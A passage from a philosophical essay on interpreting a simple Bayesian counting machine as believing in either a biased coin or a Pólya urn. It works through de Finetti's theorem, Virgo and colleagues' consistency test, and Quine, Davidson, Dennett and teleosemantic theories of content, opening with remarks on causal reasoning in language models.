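Yang and colleagues found a related effect in a smaller model, GPT-5-mini. When they supplied a well-chosen series of interventions on the crystals, the model's correct predictions rose from 48% to 90% in systems with four variables, but it recovered fewer of the causal links than when it chose its own interventions. Results like this support Ma and Narayanan's view that interaction matters, though Lampinen's network shows that a system can learn how to interact by watching. Ma and Narayanan's objection applies mainly to pure predictors and has little force against agents that have had reinforcement learning and can run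 programs, because those agents receive feedback on what they do.

Another objection applies to both kinds of system. *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* (2025) calls the causal reasoning of language models "parasitic on centuries of human causal talk". In *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* (2025), Yiu, Gopnik and colleagues similarly attribute the models' inferences to patterns in text and pictures made by people who build causal models.

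A language model's causal knowledge depends on the people who wrote its training text, but most human knowledge depends on other people too. A medical student who reads that smoking causes lung cancer relies on the researchers who established it, and we don't usually deny that the student knows it. The dependence would be more serious if the student could only understand causes that were already in the book. GPT-6 Astra's results suggest that it isn't limited to the causes in its training text, at least when somebody describes the mechanism. Tests of models trained on human text can't show whether a predictor could have arrived at the idea of a cause by itself. That would take a system whose training data never mentioned causes.

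## The coin and the urn, one machine read in two ways

Consider a predictor that has never received a word about causes. It receives a sequence of heads and tails, keeps a count of each, h and t, and predicts the next item by the formula

P(heads) = (h + 1) / (h + t + 2).

Both counts start at zero, so the first prediction is 1/2. After three heads and one tail it is 4/6, or 2/3. This machine consists only of two counts and a formula, whereas there was always some doubt about what was going on inside the trained networks. Any remaining disagreement about what it believes therefore can't come from not knowing how it works.

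On one reading, the machine is learning about a coin with a fixed bias r, its chance of landing heads on any toss. The machine starts from a uniform prior, which treats every value of r between 0 and 1 as equally likely, and each toss is evidence about r. After three heads and one tail, values near 3/4 are the most likely, and the average of all values, weighted by their probability, is 2/3. Laplace derived the formula this way in 1774.

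On another reading, the machine is tracking a Pólya urn, which starts with one black ball and one white one. Each time, someone draws a ball at random, puts it back and adds another of the same colour, and the machine receives "heads" for black and "tails" for white. After three black draws and one white, the urn holds four black balls and two white ones, so the chance of black is again 2/3.

If we read the machine as predicting coin tosses, we credit it with believing that there is a lasting object whose bias never changes and that the tosses don't affect one another. If we read it as predicting draws from an urn, we credit it with believing that there is a container whose contents change at every draw, so that each draw affects all later ones.

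### Why the predictions always agree

Take the sequence heads, heads, heads, tails. If it comes from the urn, its probability is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × 1/5 = 1/20. If it comes from a coin with bias r, its probability is r³(1 − r), and the average over all values of r is

∫₀¹ r³(1 − r) dr = 1/4 − 1/5 = 1/20.

For any sequence of h heads and t tails, both calculations give the probability h! t! / (h + t + 1)!. As Jacobs and Staton (2020) point out in *De Finetti's Construction as a Categorical Limit*, this makes every number of heads from 0 to k equally likely in k tosses, so the chance of exactly five heads in seven tosses is 1/8.

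The formula depends on the number of heads and tails, but not on their order. If the tail comes first, the urn's probabilities are 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4 × 3/5, which is 1/20 again. Statisticians call a sequence exchangeable if reordering its items never changes its probability. In the 1930s the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti proved that any endless exchangeable sequence of two outcomes has the same probabilities as flips of a coin with a randomly chosen bias. The urn's draws are exchangeable, which is why such a coin can match them.

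The sequence has to be endless. Suppose an urn holds one black ball and one white one, and someone draws both without putting either back. The two possible orders are equally likely, but the second ball always differs from the first, and no coin of unknown bias could guarantee that two tosses differ.

As the draws from a Pólya urn continue, the share of black balls approaches a limit, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. This limit corresponds to the coin's bias. The coin has its bias before the first toss, but nothing in the urn fixes the limit in advance, and the early draws influence it most.

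De Finetti held that probability does not exist outside people's opinions. His theorem let him treat talk of an unknown bias as a way of organising expectations about tosses. On that view, the machine could have expectations about heads and tails without beliefs about a coin or an urn. A phenomenalist would say much the same of Hero and the unheard tune.

Jacobs and Staton prove that every exchangeable process of this kind corresponds to exactly one probability distribution over a coin's biases. This gives the coin a mathematical status that the urn lacks, but it isn't evidence for the coin, because a reading that is available for every exchangeable process can't help us find out which process is there. Jacobs and Staton move easily between the two readings, using the same pair of numbers for the balls in an urn and for someone's belief about a coin.

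Whether the machine's first prediction counts as a prior opinion also depends on the reading. If that prediction had been 2/3, someone who favoured the coin would say that the machine was inclined to expect heads before it had any evidence. Someone who favoured the urn could say that the urn started with two black balls and one white one.

### A machine with no record of order

Three heads and one tail can arrive in four different orders, and all of them leave the machine in the same state, so nothing it does afterwards depends on the order. If the sequence really is exchangeable, losing the order doesn't make its predictions worse. As Virgo (2023) notes in *Unifilar Machines and the Adjoint Structure of Bayesian Filtering*, someone who reasons by Bayes' rule should reach the same conclusion from the same data in any order.

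The sum of the two counts shows how many items have arrived, so the machine contains a rough clock. But Kant worried that the order of perceptions might not be the order of events, and this machine doesn't retain even the order of its inputs. This is true on both readings. On the urn reading, earlier draws influence later ones, and the urn's contents are the result of that causal history, but they don't show the order in which it happened.

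### What a forced draw would show

Economists face a similar choice between explanations. People who have been unemployed, for example, are more likely to be unemployed again. Heckman (1981), in *Heterogeneity and State Dependence*, discusses two possible reasons. Unemployment may change people's later prospects, as a draw changes the urn, or these people may have differed from others all along in ways that nobody measured, like coins with different biases. Heckman calls only the first "true state dependence". The distinction matters because a scheme that found people work for a year would have lasting benefits only if a spell of unemployment did lasting harm.

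An intervention would distinguish the coin from the urn in the same way. Suppose that after three heads and one tail somebody places the coin heads up on the table. This gives no evidence about its bias, so the chance of heads on the next toss is still 2/3. But if somebody deliberately takes out a black ball and then adds another as usual, the urn holds five black balls and two white ones, and the chance of drawing black next rises to 5/7.

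| | Coin | Urn |
|---|---|---|
| What the counts record | Evidence about a fixed bias | Balls added to the original two |
| Effect of one outcome on later ones | None | Makes the same outcome more likely |
| Chance of heads after three heads and one tail | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Chance after a further heads that somebody forces | 2/3 | 5/7 |

The two barometer models also made different predictions only when somebody moved the needle. *Do Finetti* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) studies interventions on exchangeable data. Its general method assumes hidden mechanisms that stay fixed like a coin's bias, so forcing one outcome leaves the others unchanged. But the paper also describes an urn with two compartments, where an agent secretly swaps a ball after it leaves the urn. The experimenter, unaware of the swap, adds new balls according to the false result, and this changes the later draws.

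The counting machine has no input that marks an outcome as forced. It counts a forced heads like any other, raising h to 4 and giving the next heads a probability of 5/7. That is correct for the urn and wrong for the coin. This doesn't favour the urn reading, because the coin reading can explain the error as the result of missing information. A person learning about a coin would make the same mistake if they didn't know that somebody had placed it by hand.

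We could add a light that comes on whenever an outcome is forced. It would be natural to read the new machine as learning about a coin if it left forced heads out of its count, and as tracking an urn if it included them. But either would be a different machine from the original, which has nothing in it that favours one reading over the other. We could still read the machine that ignores forced heads, less naturally, as tracking an urn whose keeper adds no ball after a forced draw.

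### When a system can be read as holding beliefs

Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021) give an exact test for readings like these in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*. They define a machine as a set of states and a rule for how each input changes the state. An interpretation adds a model of some hidden thing that produces the inputs, and a map that assigns each state of the machine a belief about that thing, in the form of a probability distribution.

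The interpretation is consistent if the beliefs change as Bayes' rule requires. Suppose the machine can go from state y to state y′ when it receives input s, and let x′ be a possible condition of the hidden thing after that input. Then we need

P_y(s and x′) = P_y(s) × P_y′(x′),

where P_y is the belief that the map assigns to state y. In words, the belief assigned to the new state must be what someone with the old belief ought to conclude from the input.

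Both readings of the counting machine satisfy the equation. For the coin, the belief assigned to three heads and one tail has density 20r³(1 − r), and the chance of heads is 2/3. After another heads, the assigned belief has density 30r⁴(1 − r). The left side is therefore 20r³(1 − r) × r and the right side is 2/3 × 30r⁴(1 − r), both of which equal 20r⁴(1 − r). For the urn, the map assigns certainty to four black balls and two white ones. The left side is the chance of drawing black and ending with five black and two white, which is 2/3, and the right side is 2/3 × 1.

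So the two readings also differ in how certain the machine is. On the coin reading it never becomes certain of the coin's bias, while on the urn reading it always knows exactly what is in the urn and is uncertain only about which ball will come out.

Virgo and colleagues describe another interpretation, in which the coin's bias is either 3/4 or 1/4. Starting from equal odds, three heads and one tail make 3/4 nine times as likely as 1/4. This interpretation also passes their test, because the odds depend only on the difference between the counts. But the chance of heads would then be 0.9 × 3/4 + 0.1 × 1/4 = 0.70, while the machine's output is 2/3. The 2021 test covers only how a machine's states change. In Virgo's later framework, the machine also has an output, which must match what the assigned belief predicts. This requirement excludes the two-bias interpretation but allows the coin and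 urn interpretations.

Some interpretations fit any machine. For example, a brick that never changes can be consistently interpreted as firmly believing that every toss will land heads. A toss that lands tails doesn't rule this out, because the belief gave tails zero probability and the consistency test doesn't limit what happens after such an input. Virgo and colleagues are therefore interested in interpretations in which different states stand for different beliefs.

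Many machines have no such interpretation. Virgo and colleagues prove that if a machine has separate, countable states, and every input could lead from any state to any other, however unlikely the change, then every state must stand for the same belief. This makes their test very strict. If a stray electrical fault had one chance in a trillion of resetting the counts to any other pair of numbers, the coin and urn readings would both fail, although the machine would hardly ever behave differently. People also forget and make slips, and we don't usually conclude that they have no beliefs. Virgo and colleagues expect similar tests could cover approximate reasoning.

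They also say that whether a machine can be read in a given way is an empirical question with a definite answer, but that if several readings are consistent, nothing in the machine's internal workings picks out one of them. *Bayesian updates from coalgebraic determinisation*, a 2026 paper in the same line of work, is similarly cautious, describing the beliefs in an ideal filter as ones that "could be said to belong to an idealised Bayesian reasoner".

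### Quine's rabbit

W. V. Quine would have expected the machine's workings to leave open what the machine is about. In *Word and Object* (1960) he imagined a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The word might mean "rabbit", but it might also mean "undetached part of a rabbit", since wherever there is one there is the other. Pointing twice and asking whether this is the same gavagai as before wouldn't decide between them, because the linguist would also have to translate "same", and could adjust that translation to fit either meaning of "gavagai". In "Ontological Relativity" (1968) Quine concluded that we can say what a theory's objects are only relative to a way of translating the theory into some other language.

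An urn with b black balls and w white ones corresponds to a belief about the coin's bias r with density proportional to r^(b−1)(1 − r)^(w−1). Every statement about the urn's contents has an exact counterpart about the bias, and both readings give the same predictions.

But this dictionary fails for forced draws. Quine's rival translations preserve the truth value of every sentence in the speaker's language, including sentences about what would happen if somebody interfered. Translating the labels "mine" and "yours" for Othello discs into "black" and "white" loses nothing, so those labels are closer to what he had in mind. The coin and the urn are different theories of the world, and they appear to be translations of each other only when the machine can't represent the difference.

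Quine thought that questions about reference end when people take the words of their own language at face value. People describing the machine can do this, which is why "coin" and "urn" mean different things to them. The machine has no language of its own in which its counts could be about a coin or an urn.

### Davidson and the idea of being wrong

Donald Davidson agreed with Quine that an interpreter has choices, but he set stricter conditions for having beliefs. He held that an interpreter works out what people mean and what they believe at the same time, and can't begin without assuming that most of their beliefs are true. This principle of charity favours the coin reading of the machine when its inputs come from a coin, and the urn reading when they come from an urn.

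Davidson would probably have rejected both readings. In "Rational Animals" (1982) he describes his surprise at emptying his pocket and not finding the coin he believed was there. He thought that such surprise requires an awareness that the earlier belief was false. A believer must therefore have the idea that a belief can be mistaken, and Davidson argued that only creatures who interpret one another's speech have this idea.

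After three heads, the machine gives a tail a probability of 1/5, so if a tail comes next, the loss is about 1.6. Researchers might call this loss surprise, as they did with video predictors. But the machine only raises its tail count, t, from 0 to 1. It doesn't compare its earlier prediction with the result or mark that prediction as a mistake.

An observer can still find the machine mistaken. If heads and tails alternate forever, it will keep giving heads a probability close to 1/2, even though the next item is easy to predict. On the coin reading, it wrongly takes the tosses to be independent. Virgo and colleagues deliberately allow for such errors, because their test depends on how a machine responds to its inputs, and a reasoner can be consistent and still be wrong about the world.

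Suppose we add a third count, of how often an item differs from the one before, and have the machine switch to another rule if the outcomes alternate far too regularly for a coin. The new machine would in some sense detect that its assumption had failed, but it would have to store the previous item to do so. The original machine can't detect that order matters, because it keeps no record of order.

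Davidson would say that a system can switch rules without having the idea of a false belief. That seems right, but if having beliefs requires that idea, as he holds, then Hume's dog and every human infant have no beliefs either. His requirement may be more plausible as an account of what it takes to know that one has beliefs.

### Dennett's stances

Daniel Dennett proposed a less demanding criterion for belief. In "True Believers" (1981) he distinguished three ways of predicting what a thing will do. We take the physical stance when we use the laws that govern its parts, and the design stance when we assume that it will work as its makers intended. We take the intentional stance when we treat it as a rational agent and work out what it would do, given the beliefs and desires it ought to have. He held that anything whose behaviour we can reliably predict from the intentional stance, across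 a wide range of cases, really is a believer.

Someone who takes the intentional stance toward the counting machine, and says it thinks heads is more likely than tails, will usually predict its next output correctly. But the description "it keeps two counts and applies a formula" is shorter and gives the exact number, so talk of belief adds nothing here.

In "Real Patterns" (1991) Dennett argued that such attributions can nonetheless pick out something objective. As Freeborn states the test, a pattern is real if some description of it compresses the data and supports predictions that are much better than chance. If a sequence of 100 tosses contains 90 heads, a plain list takes 100 bits, while a code based on the machine's predictions takes about 51. The pattern is certainly real, but describing the machine as a coin or as an urn shortens the list by exactly the same amount. Dennett's test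 therefore supports what the two readings have in common but gives no reason to prefer either.

"True Believers" describes a thermostat so simple that it could equally control something other than a room's temperature. If we give it more senses and more ways to act, it fits fewer surroundings, until we can hardly describe its states without mentioning rooms and temperature. We could enrich the counting machine in the same way. A Pólya urn gets heavier by one ball with each draw, while a coin's weight stays the same, so a machine that also used readings from a set of scales would be much harder to read in both ways.

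Letting the machine act would help too. Suppose that before the first draw it can give up one point to force a black ball, and that it then gains a point for every black among the next ten draws. If the source is an urn, the forced ball raises the chance of black on each of those draws from 1/2 to 2/3, which adds about 1.7 points on average. If the source is a coin, it adds nothing. A machine designed to maximize its points that chose to force the ball would be treating its source as an urn.

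But the machine might also have treated its source as a coin and simply wanted to force draws. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) gives a test that covers goals as well as beliefs. A POMDP is a decision problem in which an agent must act without seeing the whole state of its surroundings. The test is whether a system's physical workings are consistent with its having certain beliefs and acting in the best way for a certain goal, whereas Dennett asks whether the intentional stance improves our predictions. The machine would pass with urn beliefs and a desire for points, and also with coin beliefs and a desire to force draws. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) continues this work on attributing goals and beliefs.

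### What the machine is for

Virgo and colleagues leave open the possibility that something outside the machine, such as what its designer intended or what evolution selected it for, might single out one interpretation. Several philosophers have built theories of content on this idea.

Fred Dretske held that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. His best-known example is a kind of marine bacterium that contains tiny magnets. In the northern hemisphere, the magnets guide it down towards magnetic north, away from surface water whose oxygen would kill it. If it is moved to the southern hemisphere, the magnets guide it up to its death. One could say that they now misrepresent where the safe water is, or that they correctly represent the direction of magnetic north. Dretske doubted that anything in so simple a system determines which description is right.

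Ruth Millikan explains what a signal represents by how other parts of the organism use it. A frog's brain produces a signal that makes its tongue shoot out at small dark moving things. On her account the signal is about food, because the response helped the frog's ancestors only when the target was food. Nicholas Shea, in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), applies a related idea to systems shaped by learning as well as by evolution. He argues that a state's content depends on which of its relations to the world explain how the system came to succeed at its task.

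These theories can determine whether the machine's counts are about a coin or an urn. If a casino built the machine to detect bent coins, its counts would be about bias, and would remain so even if somebody later connected it to an urn. If a warehouse had built the same machine to keep track of balls in an urn, its counts would be about balls. What a trained network's states are about would depend on where its training data came from. Training rewards only good predictions, and the same predictions work equally well for coins and urns. But the training sequences came from one or the other, and that source is part of why the network succeeded.

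It follows that two networks with identical parameters could represent different things. Two data files might contain exactly the same heads and tails, one recorded from coins and the other from urns, and networks trained on them in the same way would have the same parameters despite their different sources. Similarly, a photograph of one twin is not a photograph of the other, even if the two prints are indistinguishable.

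We can learn from a photograph's history whom it shows, but that history doesn't give the photograph any grasp of the person. The comparison suggests that if we learned the machine's inputs came from coins, we would know what its counts were about, but the machine would be no better able to handle a forced toss.

The functional theories are less useful for deciding whether a state represents an object in the world or the signals that come from it. In the casino, the machine's counts tracked both the coin and the signals on the wire from the camera pointed at it, and its success depended on both. Dretske thought that a system with several routes to the same thing, such as sight and touch, would have a better claim to represent the thing itself, but the counting machine has only one route.

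In 1987 Davidson described a case that is awkward for any theory that relies on history. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp and, by chance, turns it into an exact copy of him. The copy walks home and seems to recognise his friends, but it has no past. Davidson concluded that it would have no thoughts, and Millikan accepts much the same conclusion. Many people find this hard to believe, though they might readily accept that a counting machine assembled by lightning represented nothing.

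### Relative to an interpretation, but not arbitrary

The test of Virgo and colleagues limits which systems can be interpreted as having beliefs, because the map has to work for every input the machine could receive in every state. This blocks the argument that if belief is relative to an interpretation, anything can believe anything. Hilary Putnam gave an argument of roughly this kind in *Representation and Reality* (1988). A rock passes through a series of physical states, and we can pair these with the steps of any simple program after the fact, so the rock appears to have run the program. But a rock that happened to match the machine's states for three heads and a tail would not have changed in the right way if the last toss had been a head.

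Temperature shows how something can be relative without being arbitrary. The number we give for a bath's temperature depends on whether we use Celsius or Fahrenheit, but not on our wishes, and the hotter of two baths has the higher number on both scales. Davidson compared different interpretations of a speaker to different scales of measurement.

On both the coin and the urn reading, the counting machine gives heads a higher probability than tails after three heads and one tail, changes its prediction less with each new result as the counts grow, and keeps no record of order. We can also check that it uses its counts by changing h from 3 to 8, which raises the prediction from 2/3 to 9/11. These are facts about the machine, just as its weight is.

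The two readings attribute different beliefs to the machine. On the coin reading, it believes in a lasting bias, while on the urn reading, it believes that draws affect later draws. The comparison with temperature fails here because Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same facts, whereas forcing a draw would change later chances with the urn but not with the coin. We could say that the machine believes in a coin relative to one interpretation, but that would describe the interpretation rather than the machine. Unless the machine's history settles the matter, it seems better to say that it has no belief about whether draws affect one another.

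### Whether people are in the same position

Some human expectations are like the machine's. A basketball fan might expect more of a player after each successful shot. Each basket could be evidence that the player is good (the coin reading), or it could make the player more confident and so more likely to score again (the urn reading). The fan may never have considered which. We could ask what she would expect if the defenders had stood aside and let the player score. If she decided only on hearing the question, we would be wrong to say that her earlier expectations already contained the answer.

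Once she has answered, though, she is no longer in the machine's position. She can say that the player is simply good, bet accordingly, notice that she was wrong, and suggest a way to find out. A rival interpretation would have to fit all of this in addition to her rising expectations. People who learn about real coins can also pick them up and place them, and the concept of a coin they bring to the task includes views about what would happen if they did.

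Quine would reply that more evidence doesn't solve the problem, because however much the fan says, another translation could take her words to be about stages or parts of players. He thought this was true of everyone's words, including his own. John Searle objected in 1987 that people know from their own case that they mean rabbits and not rabbit parts. He argued that if Quine's theory implies there is no difference, the theory has left something out.

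Searle's objection is hard to dismiss, but we don't need it to distinguish the fan from the machine. We can tell from what she says and does about forced baskets whether she thinks one success leads to another. Nobody could find that out about the machine by watching it or taking it apart.
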